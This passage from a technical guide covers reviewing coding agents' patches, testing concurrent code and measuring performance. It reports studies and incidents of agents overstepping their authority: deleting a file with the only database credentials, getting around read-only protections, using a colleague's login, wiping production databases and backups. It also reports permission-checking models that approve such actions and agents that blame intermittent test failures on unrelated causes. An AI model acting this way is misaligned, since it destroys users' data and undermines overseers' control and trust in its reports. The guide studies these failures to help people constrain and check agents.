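Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing unneeded code from finished patches. When they asked each model to justify every edit in its patch and drop those it couldn't, the models removed 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about two thirds of what they removed was unneeded. The other method automatically removed any code that wasn't needed for the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests to pass. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved their task. GenProg's patches had a similar fault a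 decade ago, when the tool deleted code whose behavior the tests didn't check.

### Unrequested edits that are worth keeping

Some of what agents add without being asked is useful. Goel and colleagues evaluated agents' extra tests by planting 1,962 small bugs in patched code. The added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught more than a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. An owner who forbids every unrequested line loses these tests, along with locks and permission checks that the request left out.

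Even a useful edit may not belong in a patch meant for something else. A reviewer who expects a three-line repair may overlook a change of behaviour in line 40, and if the two aren't separate, undoing the extra change later also means undoing the repair. The agent can put such edits in their own patch, or describe them and let the owner decide. New tests for the requested behaviour are an easy exception to allow in advance. Later sections cover the burden that larger code places on maintainers and their complaints about patches that break other code.

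Agents also have trouble recognising when no further edit is worthwhile. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java programs that were already clean. Most were textbook algorithms, and ten were highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor each program (improve its structure without changing what it does), without saying what to improve or why. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

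On the algorithm programs, GPT-5.4 changed about 31 times the original number of lines before it first left the code alone or ran out of turns. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, after about three turns on average, but it started again under further requests and changed nearly seven times the original number of lines. Measured code quality improved mostly in the first turn. After that, classes became more dependent on one another, and agents sometimes deleted their earlier additions.

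The experiment shows that an agent won't reliably supply a stopping point when the request lacks one. It doesn't show that agents rewrite clean code unprompted, because a user who asks for refactoring ten times has arguably requested ten edits, and Jiang and colleagues call their user "semi-adversarial". The owner can supply a stopping point by asking for something that can be finished, such as removing the rounding code that two functions duplicate.

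### Files, data and services within reach

An agent can damage things outside the program because it runs commands with much the same access as its user. Researchers call an agent overeager when it goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to do a harmless task.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a folder of five files that a user casually asks the agent to tidy. Two files are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the login details for a live database. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, which would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

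Qu and colleagues published a benchmark of 500 such scenarios in May 2026. They compared fingerprints of every file before and after each run. They also logged the agent's commands and file reads, because comparing fingerprints can't show that an agent opened a file of passwords.

The team first tested whether agents behave differently when the prompt states what they may touch. They used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt set out the authorised scope. The table shows how often Claude Code exceeded that scope with each of three models.

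| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers picked these 76 scenarios by hand and warn that the differences are an upper limit. In the full benchmark, where wording, files and other details also varied, stating the scope lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The absolute rates may also be somewhat high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

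The product in which the model ran had a larger effect. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks switched off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Across the three models tested in both products, OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so its caution did not appear to reduce completion.

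Newer models still overstep, but how often depends heavily on the situation. In November 2026, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 recorded coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had another model play the user and supply the results of commands from there on. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, for a total of 900 audits:

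- When the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, the agents edited files anyway in 6% to 31% of audits, with Kimi K3 the worst. Some of these edits affected only comments or documentation.
- When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's lay in a nearby file, it used the colleague's in 1% to 6% of audits.
- When the file it needed to edit was read-only, it got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits.

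The last result may be less alarming than it looks, because a read-only file can be a deliberate safeguard or a setup mistake, and the agent was not told which. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

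### What happens when the user states the scope

The strongest evidence for stating the scope comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete the outdated results of certain experiments. The agent is supposed to delete only the user's own results, but the request doesn't mention ownership, and an agent tried to delete someone else's.

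Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agents attempted, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Such actions almost never happened when the user named the exact target, but between 31% and 75% of requests led to at least one when the user gave a range of tickets and left the agent to work out the targets.

Each product also has a permission checker, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Neither a stronger model nor more information about the targets reliably lowered these rates. Telling the checker that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help unless the checker also has the rule that colleagues' files are off limits.

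Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same recorded actions, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked fewer legitimate ones than before. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, and more runs ended in the correct final state.

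These are best-case figures. The researchers derived each sentence from the answer key, whereas a real user has to think of the rule first. The tasks also depended on exactly the rules that the sentences supplied, which may be why the effect was so much larger than the 2.6 points in the mixed benchmark. Kimi K3's 13 violations show that some models break a rule they have been given.

### When the agent is wrong about what it is deleting

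A stated scope doesn't help if the agent misjudges what falls inside it. The engineer Alexey Grigorev described such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, where it would share a setup with DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had advised against sharing, but Grigorev didn't want the cost and trouble of two setups. He managed the cloud with Terraform, which can create or destroy whole networks, servers and databases with one command.

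The agent ran a Terraform command that was supposed to clean up duplicates but instead wiped the course platform, including its database, two and a half years of records and the recovery snapshots. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up real systems with ones that were safe to delete (Fortune, 2026). Grigorev later recovered the database.

An instruction to delete only the duplicates would probably not have prevented this, because the mistake was about which things were duplicates. Someone might have caught the mistake by reading a list of what the command was about to destroy, which Terraform can print without destroying anything.

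Backups need protection from the agent too. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider deleted both. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the provider eventually recovered the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions. Such a delay gives people time to cancel a mistaken deletion.

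### A procedure for the ledger

Suppose the owner asks an agent to fix the self-transfer bug. The procedure has four steps.

**State the scope.** The request should include what the agent may change and what to do if that isn't enough:

> Fix `transfer` so that an account that pays itself keeps its balance. You may edit `transfer` in `ledger.py` and add tests to `test_transfer.py`. Use only the test database. If the fix needs any other change, stop and ask.

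Asking for a small patch is a poor substitute for specifying which code may change. Earlier research cited by Goel and colleagues found that asking agents to keep their patches minimal barely helps. The last sentence of the request matters because the cause of a bug may lie outside the permitted code, and an agent that cannot ask must either give up or edit code it was not allowed to change.

The owner writes the scope as lists of what may change, which a program can compare with the result. The agent's access should match these lists. If its login works only on the test database, it can't delete the live one, even if it misunderstands the task. The list must be written before any command that deletes data runs, because a later comparison can't restore the data.

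**Compare before and after.** Each kind of change needs its own comparison.

| What should stay put | What may change | How to compare | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program state | The source and target balances | A snapshot of the ledger around each transfer | Reads, changes the function reverses, inputs nobody tried |
| Code | `transfer` and its tests | The diff | Whether a permitted edit was necessary |
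| Files, data and services | The two named files and the test database | File fingerprints, a list of cloud resources, a log of commands | Anything outside the folders, resources and commands recorded |

Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes, isn't enough to check which files an agent has changed. Projects usually set Git to ignore files that hold passwords, and Git doesn't report when an ignored file is deleted. An agent could delete `.env.old` without the deletion appearing in the diff.

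For each change outside the lists, and each one inside them that looks unrelated to the bug, the agent should name the requirement that makes it necessary. The owner can then undo the change and rerun the tests. If a test fails, the change probably belongs in the patch; otherwise, the owner has to decide whether they want the behaviour. Suppose the agent added a lock and explains that simultaneous transfers could otherwise overwrite each other's balances. No test fails without the lock, but the owner wants correct balances, so they keep it and add a check for it. If the agent also renamed the ledger's fields and can't name a requirement for doing so, the owner reverts the renaming.

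## Checking code whose result depends on timing

The owner kept the agent's lock at the end of the previous section but still needs a check for it. The check has to show what happens when two transfers overlap.

A program can do several things at once by running several threads. Each thread carries out its own sequence of steps and shares memory with the others. A bank's server, for example, might handle each customer's request in a separate thread. The operating system controls which thread runs when and can pause one at almost any point to run another. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of all the threads can happen.

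### Two transfers from one account

Suppose an account holds 100, and its owner pays 30 to one person and 50 to another at the same moment. Transfer A (30) and transfer B (50) each read the balance, subtract their amount and write back the result. The account should end at 20. Since each transfer must read before it writes, there are six possible interleavings:

| Order of the steps | Final balance |
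|---|---|
| A reads 100, A writes 70, B reads 70, B writes 20 | 20 |
| B reads 100, B writes 50, A reads 50, A writes 20 | 20 |
| A reads 100, B reads 100, A writes 70, B writes 50 | 50 |
| B reads 100, A reads 100, A writes 70, B writes 50 | 50 |
| A reads 100, B reads 100, B writes 50, A writes 70 | 70 |
| B reads 100, A reads 100, B writes 50, A writes 70 | 70 |

Four of the six lose an update because one transfer overwrites the other's result. Both recipients still get their money, so the ledger's total rises by 30 or 50. Putting the subtraction on one line, as in `ledger[source] -= amount`, doesn't remove the problem. Python still reads and then writes, and whether another thread can run in between depends on the Python version.

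A check for sufficient funds can fail in a similar way. Two transfers of 60 can both read a balance of 100 and go ahead, leaving the account at minus 20.

The unlocked code contains a data race: two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing in the program determines the order. A lock can prevent this because only one thread can hold it at a time. If each transfer holds the lock from its read to its write, only the top two rows of the table remain possible. If a programmer locks the read and the write separately, the data race is gone, but all six interleavings can still happen.

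Locks can also cause deadlocks. One lock for the whole ledger makes every transfer wait for every other, so a programmer might give each account its own. If a transfer from account 3 to account 8 locks 3 while a transfer from 8 to 3 locks 8, each waits for the lock the other holds, and neither finishes. The usual remedy is to lock the lower-numbered account first in every transfer. A transfer from an account to itself needs separate treatment, since a thread that tries to take an ordinary lock it already holds will wait forever.

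### Why the obvious test passes

The obvious test starts A and B in two threads, waits for both to finish and checks that the balance is 20. Starting a thread usually takes much longer than a transfer, so A has normally finished before B begins. The test therefore fails less often than the two times in three it would if the six interleavings were equally likely.

Failures that depend on timing can be rare. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) describes a small shared list with a bug that lets one thread overwrite an item another has just added, much like a lost update. On an eight-core computer, a two-thread test of the list often had to run more than a thousand times to fail once.

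As with the random cases of a property-based test, a hundred runs would usually miss a failure this rare. Repeated runs may do even worse than random cases, because runs on one machine have similar timing and may repeat the same few interleavings. Programmers try to vary the timing by running the program under heavy load, sometimes for days or weeks. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), describe this stress testing as slow and expensive, and the bugs it does find are hard to reproduce. Even adding a line that prints the balance can change the timing enough to make the failure disappear.

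### Race detectors

A race detector can find a data race even in a run that ends with the right balance. It works in three steps:

1. It records every access to shared memory, with the thread and the locks that thread holds.
2. It looks for two accesses to the same memory by different threads, at least one of them a write.
3. It reports the pair if the threads held no lock in common and nothing else forced an order, such as one thread waiting for the other to finish.

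A detector could report a race on the source balance in the unlocked `transfer`, even though A finished before B started. ThreadSanitizer is a widely used detector for C and C++.

Some races that detectors report are harmless. Detectors can also miss lost updates, for example when a programmer has locked the read and the write separately. A detector can report only accesses that the test makes, so someone still has to write a test in which several threads use the same ledger.

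### Controlling the order

A more direct method is to force the bad interleaving. The following test does so by hand, replacing the ledger with one that makes each thread pause after reading account 0 until the other has read it too.

```python
import threading

class PausingLedger(dict):
    def __init__(self, balances):
        super().__init__(balances)
        self.both_have_read = threading.Barrier(2, timeout=1)

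    def __getitem__(self, account):
        balance = super().__getitem__(account)
        if account == 0:
            try:
                self.both_have_read.wait()
            except threading.BrokenBarrierError:
                pass
        return balance

def test_overlapping_transfers():
    ledger = PausingLedger({0: 100, 1: 0, 2: 0})
    a = threading.Thread(target=transfer, args=(ledger, 0, 1, 30))
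    b = threading.Thread(target=transfer, args=(ledger, 0, 2, 50))
    a.start(); b.start()
    a.join(); b.join()
    assert sum(ledger.values()) == 100
```

Without a lock, both transfers read 100 before either writes, so the test fails every time. With a lock around the whole transfer, B can't read while A is waiting. A's wait times out after a second, A continues, B runs next, and the test passes. This is the check the owner wanted for the agent's lock, but it covers only one bad ordering and relies on `transfer` reading balances with `ledger[...]`.

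For whole programs, a tool called a controlled scheduler decides which thread runs next, in place of the operating system. It lets one thread run at a time, stops that thread at each lock or other chosen operation, picks the next thread and records the choice. If a run fails, the tool can replay the recorded choices to reproduce the failure.

The tool can then work through the interleavings systematically, trying a different one in each run. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, describes CHESS, a Microsoft tool that does this. In one case, a nightly job had repeated a test many times for months before the test hung once. CHESS found a deadlock in just over 20 seconds, after 6,737 interleavings, and could then reproduce it immediately.

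Exploring every interleaving is possible only for small programs. Two threads with 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. CHESS therefore starts with the interleavings that have the fewest preemptions, which are points where the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. Only 40 of the 138 billion have at most one preemption, and one is enough to lose an update if the scheduler interrupts A after its read, lets B finish, and then resumes A. If all 40 pass, no interleaving with at most one preemption breaks the rule for that input, provided the tool can switch threads at every step that matters. Other amounts or accounts need separate runs.

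### A random scheduler with a guarantee

For larger programs, Burckhardt and colleagues proposed probabilistic concurrency testing, which picks interleavings at random but guarantees a minimum chance of finding a bug. The chance depends on the bug's depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints that will trigger it. The lost update has depth 2 because A must read before B writes, and B must write before A writes. Deadlocks between two threads also usually have depth 2.

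With n threads, at most k steps in total and a target depth of d, each run works like this:

1. Give the threads different random priorities.
2. Pick d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
4. When a thread reaches a change point, drop its priority below all the starting ones.

Each run then finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

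1 / (n k^(d−1))

To trigger the lost update, the scheduler must choose a suitable order of priorities, which has a chance of at least 1/n, and place a change point in exactly the right position, which has a chance of 1/k. With n = 2 threads, k = 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run therefore has at least a 1/2000 chance of finding the bug. By the same formula as for random test cases, about 6,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding it. A bug of depth 3 needs about 6 million runs for the same chance.

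This is a worst case. In our example the scheduler can interrupt either transfer, which doubles the chance of finding the bug and halves the number of runs needed. Burckhardt and colleagues' tool counts only steps where threads synchronise, which makes k smaller.

Tossing a coin at every step to choose the next thread can do much worse than assigning random priorities. Suppose there are two threads, and a bug appears only if a particular one takes 20 steps before the other takes any. The coin has to pick that thread 20 times in a row, which has about a one in a million chance. Random priorities produce that order in half of all runs, because the thread with the higher priority keeps running.

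The guarantee doesn't cover deeper bugs or other inputs, and the test must also detect errors. A lost update doesn't crash the program, so 6,000 runs would not reveal it unless the test checks the total.

### How well models write concurrent code

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark of 115 tasks that ask for a multithreaded Java program. The researchers took 43 tasks from a standard textbook, had a model write variations, and kept 72 of those after checking them by hand. Java PathFinder then explored the thread interleavings of each program that compiled, within limits on time and depth. It checked for deadlocks, data races, uncaught errors and programs that never start a second thread.

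| Model | Passed on the first try | Passed at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |

These models are all well behind the strongest of late 2026, and they answered in one attempt without running any code. The published error counts add up for Claude Opus 4.1, though not for every model. Of its 37 failed programs, seven had data races, five deadlocked, nine ended in an uncaught error and one didn't compile. On the other 15, the checker stopped early. Huang and colleagues counted those as failures because the checker had completed on their reference solutions, but some of the 15 may have been correct.

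The checker also passed some wrong programs. The researchers read 115 of the programs that had passed and found that nine didn't do what the task asked. In one, each thread avoided data races by creating its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. Java PathFinder can check a rule such as "the total stays the same" only if someone has written it into the program.

Agents that can run their code make a related mistake. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, November 2026) tested five open-weight models on writing numerical programs that split their work into parallel tasks. One model, qwen3.6:35b, produced 29 programs with correct output, but seven of those meant to be parallel ran entirely in sequence. The model's outputs were correct at every thread count from 1 to 64, so a test that compared only outputs would have accepted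 these seven programs.

Of the 42 programs that failed in that study, only two had tasks that didn't wait for each other properly. In one, the agent named the wrong variables when declaring dependencies between tasks, so nothing enforced their order. Bantel and colleagues timed only two runs at each thread count, without a controlled scheduler, so they could have missed rarer timing bugs.

### Agents that test concurrent code

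Writing useful multithreaded tests is hard for agents too. In *ConCovUp*, Cai, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write such tests for nine C and C++ libraries. They listed pairs of places in the code that access the same shared variable, where at least one of the two writes to it. A test covered a pair if two different threads reached the two places and accessed the same memory.

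Claude Code's own tests covered 36.6% of the pairs on average. Giving it a list of the pairs to aim for raised this only to 39.2%. The full system also works backwards from each place to find inputs that reach it, and shows the agent which pairs its tests have missed, which raised coverage to 68.1%. With the same system, GPT 5.4 reached 55.9% and Kimi K2.5 reached 28.1%.

A common fault was that each thread worked on its own object. In tests of the compression library zlib, the threads called the right functions but often on separate data streams. A test that gave each transfer its own ledger would have the same fault, because no update could be lost. Anyone who reviews an agent's concurrency test should check that the threads share an object.

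Coverage is necessary for finding bugs but not sufficient, since a covered pair may have run in a harmless order. ThreadSanitizer gave 19 warnings on the tests, and each needs investigation to confirm whether it is a bug.

In *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, October 2026), an agent steers a controlled scheduler. The agent, also running Claude Sonnet 4.6, looks at which variables the threads share in ordinary runs, reads the code and guesses what could go wrong. It then writes a short plan, which for the ledger might be "A reads, B writes, A writes". The scheduler holds threads back to follow the plan and makes all its other choices at random. If nothing fails, the agent revises the plan or drops the idea.

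On 75 program variants with 1,500 planted bugs, REINS found 769 in five hours per program. The best conventional tool found 731, and probabilistic concurrency testing found 413 or 489, depending on its depth setting. Each tool ran only once, so REINS's lead of 38 bugs may not be repeatable. On smaller programs, REINS needed far fewer runs than the other tools but took hundreds of times longer, because the agent spent minutes reasoning. It makes sense to run a fast random scheduler first and use the agent to look for the remaining bugs. On one program, REINS found every bug that plain random scheduling found, and more than twice as many in total.

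REINS also found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and the developers have fixed three. One was in Firefox's JavaScript engine, where a thread counted items while holding a lock, released the lock, and then updated a flag based on the count. Another thread could add an item between the release and the update, so the flag wrongly showed that there were none. The engine used the flag to decide whether to check memory accesses, so a bad access could crash it.

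REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions, so on the ledger it too needs a test that checks the total.

An agent may also report a timing bug that doesn't exist, and an ordinary test can't easily show whether the bug is real when the alleged failure is rare. Moine and colleagues therefore have the agent supply a specific interleaving and a proof that it leads to the bug, which a proof checker verifies. This cost less than a dollar per planted bug on average. The method works for a large part of OCaml, and the agent also found two new bugs in a library of shared data structures and proved that they exist.

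### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Sometimes a timing bug first appears as a flaky test, but not every flaky test points to a bug in the program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of 201 likely fixes for flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, in which there were three main causes:

- **Waiting for something to finish.** A test pauses for one second and then checks the balance, but on a busy machine the transfer takes longer.
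- **Concurrency.** Threads interleave in an order that the programmer didn't expect.
- **Test order.** One test leaves money in an account, and another passes only if it runs earlier.

Developers often respond by rerunning the tests. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that developers rerun 3.2% of builds (automatic rounds of compiling and testing), and that about two thirds of these builds give a different result even though the code has not changed. Earlier research cited in *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) found repeated builds in 55% of code reviews at OpenStack, a large cloud software project.

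Agents may write flaky tests more often than people do. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues searched Python test files for patterns that often cause flakiness (*Beyond Test Presence*, July 2026). They found 0.44 per file in agents' work (0.41 in a random sample) and 0.30 per file in people's. The difference came mainly from random values and file access. Fixed pauses, the pattern most closely tied to timing, were slightly less common in agents' files than in people's (1.3% against 1.9%).

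This is weak evidence that agents' tests fail more often. A test can use random values safely, and Jhanglani and colleagues published no results from rerunning the tests. Their tool also recognised assertions in 16% of the agents' files but 7% of the human ones, so the agents' files may have contained more test code.

What an agent does after an intermittent failure matters more. Suppose a lost update makes a test fail once in 20 runs. An agent that allows itself three attempts and stops at the first pass will report the failure only if all three fail, which happens once in 8,000 times. The owner therefore has almost no chance of hearing about the bug, even though one failure of a sound test proves that the program can break the rule. Agents in a study described in an earlier section were quick to blame failures on unrelated problems, which is especially easy to do when a failure is intermittent.

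The owner can instead tell the agent to report every failure, including those that disappear on a rerun, and to keep the random seed or recorded schedule. The agent should then run the test a few hundred times, report how often it fails, and find out whether the test or the program is at fault. If a test uses a fixed pause, it can usually wait for the event itself instead, with a time limit.

After a repair, a test that used to fail once in 20 runs should pass at least 59 times in a row, because fewer passes could easily be luck. Even 59 passes can mislead if the agent has only added a short delay that makes the bad interleaving rarer. A test that forces the bad interleaving avoids this problem.

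### What these methods leave unchecked

Controlled schedulers usually act as if every write became visible to all threads at once, but real processors and compilers may reorder reads and writes to save time. One thread might store a new balance and then set a flag to show that the balance is ready, but another thread might see the flag before the new balance. Such code can pass in every interleaving a scheduler tries and still fail on a real machine. Moine and colleagues' proofs don't cover these effects either. In Java and C++, ordinary locks prevent them, which is a good reason to fix data races that look harmless.

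A lock in memory also works only within one running copy of the program. Many servers run several copies that share a database, and two copies can each hold their own `ledger_lock` while they change the same account. The database then has to protect the account, and the test has to run two copies. If the accounts are on different machines, a message can get lost or a machine can crash after the money leaves the source account but before it reaches the target. Testing for these faults requires a simulator that causes them on purpose, like the one TigerBeetle's developers use.

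These methods also don't show whether transfers finish on time under load, because a controlled scheduler slows the program down and runs one thread at a time. Suppose each transfer holds the ledger's lock for 5 milliseconds and 1,000 transfers arrive together. Every balance will be correct, but the last customer will wait 5 seconds, which exceeds the 2-second limit.

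## Setting and measuring limits on speed and resource use

A customer who waits 5 seconds for a lock still sees the right balance, so comparing outputs will not reveal the wait. Two programs with identical outputs can differ without limit in running time, because a programmer can always add a loop that does nothing useful. They can also differ without limit in memory use, number of network calls and the cost of running them.

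The following version of `transfer` finds its two accounts by looking at every account in the ledger:

```python
def transfer(ledger, source, target, amount):
    for account in ledger:
        if account == source:
            ledger[account] -= amount
        if account == target:
            ledger[account] += amount
    return ledger[source], ledger[target]
```

It passes the three tests, keeps the total balance unchanged and handles a transfer from an account to itself. But on a ledger of 100,000 accounts, it takes about 10 billion steps to make 100,000 transfers, while the plain version takes about 100,000. At 10 million steps a second, that is about 17 minutes instead of a hundredth of a second.

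The tests don't show this because their ledger has only two accounts. Python takes far longer to start than to look at two accounts, so both versions seem equally fast. Larger inputs would reveal the difference, but *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that projects generally want their unit tests to run quickly.

Small tests can hide other performance problems too. Suppose a report on 1,000 accounts sends the database a separate query for each account's owner. If each query takes 5 milliseconds, the report takes 5 seconds, although a single query could have fetched all the owners. A test with three accounts finishes in 15 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to notice the problem.

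Coding agents are themselves programs that cost money to run, because users pay for the text the model reads and writes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a coding agent whose project had more than 300 tests, none of which limited how much text the model could use. Some releases passed all their tests even though the agent had become less effective or less efficient.

### Writing a limit that someone can check

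"Transfers stay fast" is too vague to test. A usable limit names the workload, the machine and the share of requests that must meet it. For the ledger, it might be:

> On a server with 8 cores and 16 GB of memory, with 1 million accounts and 1,000 transfers arriving at the same time, 99% of transfers finish within 1 second and all of them within 2 seconds. Each transfer makes at most four database queries, and the program uses less than 2 GB of memory.

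The 99% figure is a percentile. An average can hide slow requests. If 95 transfers take 10 milliseconds each and five take 2 seconds each, the average is only about 110 milliseconds. Fixing the workload also matters, because no finite set of runs can refute a limit on the average over all possible runs, but anyone can measure the average and percentiles of one batch of 1,000 transfers.

The workload also determines how strict the limit is. Without the words "arriving together", the version that holds the ledger's lock for 5 milliseconds would pass easily.

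When nobody knows what limit to set, the owner can measure the current version and require that a patch make it no more than, say, 10% slower.

### Comparing the new version with the old

The same code takes a different time on each run, because other programs use the processor at the same time and its caches hold different data. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on how badly this can distort measurements. In one study, the order in which a program's files were linked changed the program's speed enough to turn an apparent gain into a loss. In another, researchers using rented cloud machines could detect a 10% slowdown only when they ran both versions on the same machine in random order.

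A fair comparison runs both versions many times on the same machine, alternating between them. Qi and colleagues used the order old, new, new, old. If the machine slows down steadily as it heats up, the four runs might be delayed by 0, 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds. Each version is delayed by 3 milliseconds in total, so the drift cancels out.

They ran each version in 12 separate processes and counted a gain only if median resource use fell by at least 5% and a statistical test supported the difference. A simpler check is to run the two versions in pairs, choosing at random which goes first. If they are equally fast, the new version has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of recording the shorter time in ten out of ten pairs.

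### Doubling the input

A limit measured at one size doesn't show what will happen when the ledger grows. A growth test runs the program on an input, doubles the input and compares the times. If the time is roughly proportional to nᵏ, where n is the size of the input, then

time(2n) / time(n) ≈ 2ᵏ

If running time grows as n^k, doubling the input size n doubles the time for linear work (k = 1) and quadruples it for quadratic work (k = 2). If a run takes 1.2 seconds and a run on twice the input takes 4.6, the ratio is 3.8 and k is about 1.9, so the work is close to quadratic.

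The table shows approximate steps for the two versions of `transfer` when there are as many transfers as accounts.

| Accounts and transfers | Plain version | Version that scans every account |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 4 million |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

The ratio is much the same on a fast machine as on a slow one, so a growth test can run on a laptop. But the inputs have to be large enough for the work to take longer than the start-up. If starting takes 100 milliseconds and the work takes 1, doubling the work changes the total from 101 to 102, so any program's running time looks nearly constant.

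The tester also has to double the number of accounts while keeping the number of transfers fixed. The plain version's time then barely changes, while the scan's time doubles. Doubling only the transfers would double the time of both versions, so the test wouldn't reveal the scan's slowness. If the scan stopped as soon as it had found both accounts, the test would also need to use accounts near the end of the ledger.

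A growth test does not measure constant factors. A version that does everything 50 times has the same ratios as one that does it once, so the owner still needs a limit in seconds.

### Counting operations instead of seconds

Clocks are noisy, but a count of operations is often the same on every run. This test uses a ledger that counts how many times the code looks at an account:

```python
class CountingLedger(dict):
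    def __init__(self, balances):
        super().__init__(balances)
        self.looks = 0

    def __getitem__(self, account):
        self.looks += 1
        return super().__getitem__(account)

    def __iter__(self):
        for account in super().__iter__():
            self.looks += 1
            yield account

def test_transfer_looks_at_few_accounts():
    ledger = CountingLedger({a: 100 for a in range(1000)})
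    transfer(ledger, 0, 999, 30)
    assert ledger.looks <= 10
```

The plain version makes four lookups and passes, while the scanning version makes more than 1,000 and fails on any machine, within milliseconds. Programmers can count database queries, network calls or memory allocations in the same way. The count covers only what the test intercepts, so this ledger would miss a scan that used `ledger.items()`. Counts also ignore duration, and one slow query can take longer than ten quick ones.

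When a test can check speed only by measuring time, its limit needs some slack. In a patch to the scheduling software Cal.com that Qi and colleagues describe, the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Devin added a test with a limit of 2 seconds, which a maintainer tightened to 1. A busy machine is unlikely to push the calculation past that limit, but the calculation could become about 14 times slower before the test failed.

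### How well agents make programs faster

Researchers have built three benchmarks from speed improvements that human developers made to real projects. An agent receives the code from before the improvement and tries to make it faster without changing its results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the benchmark times | How it judges a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | A slow example program that the agent can see | Its speedup divided by the human expert's |
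| GSO | 102 | Hidden performance tests | It succeeds if it reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | The project's own unit tests | By how far it reduces their running time |

All three also check that the results stay correct. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that the agents they tested solved fewer than 5% of the benchmark's tasks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 44% and GPT-5.5 40%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page.

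On SWE-fficiency, the best agent in late 2025, running Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225. By June 2026, MiniMax M3 had reached 0.348, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page. A typical patch achieves much more than the quarter to a third of an expert's speedup that these scores seem to show. In July 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues calculated in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that the median patch by Claude Opus 4.6 was about as fast as the expert's, although the model scored only 0.155.

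The low scores come from the way the benchmark averages. If rᵢ is the agent's speedup on task i divided by the expert's, the score over N tasks is the harmonic mean

N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

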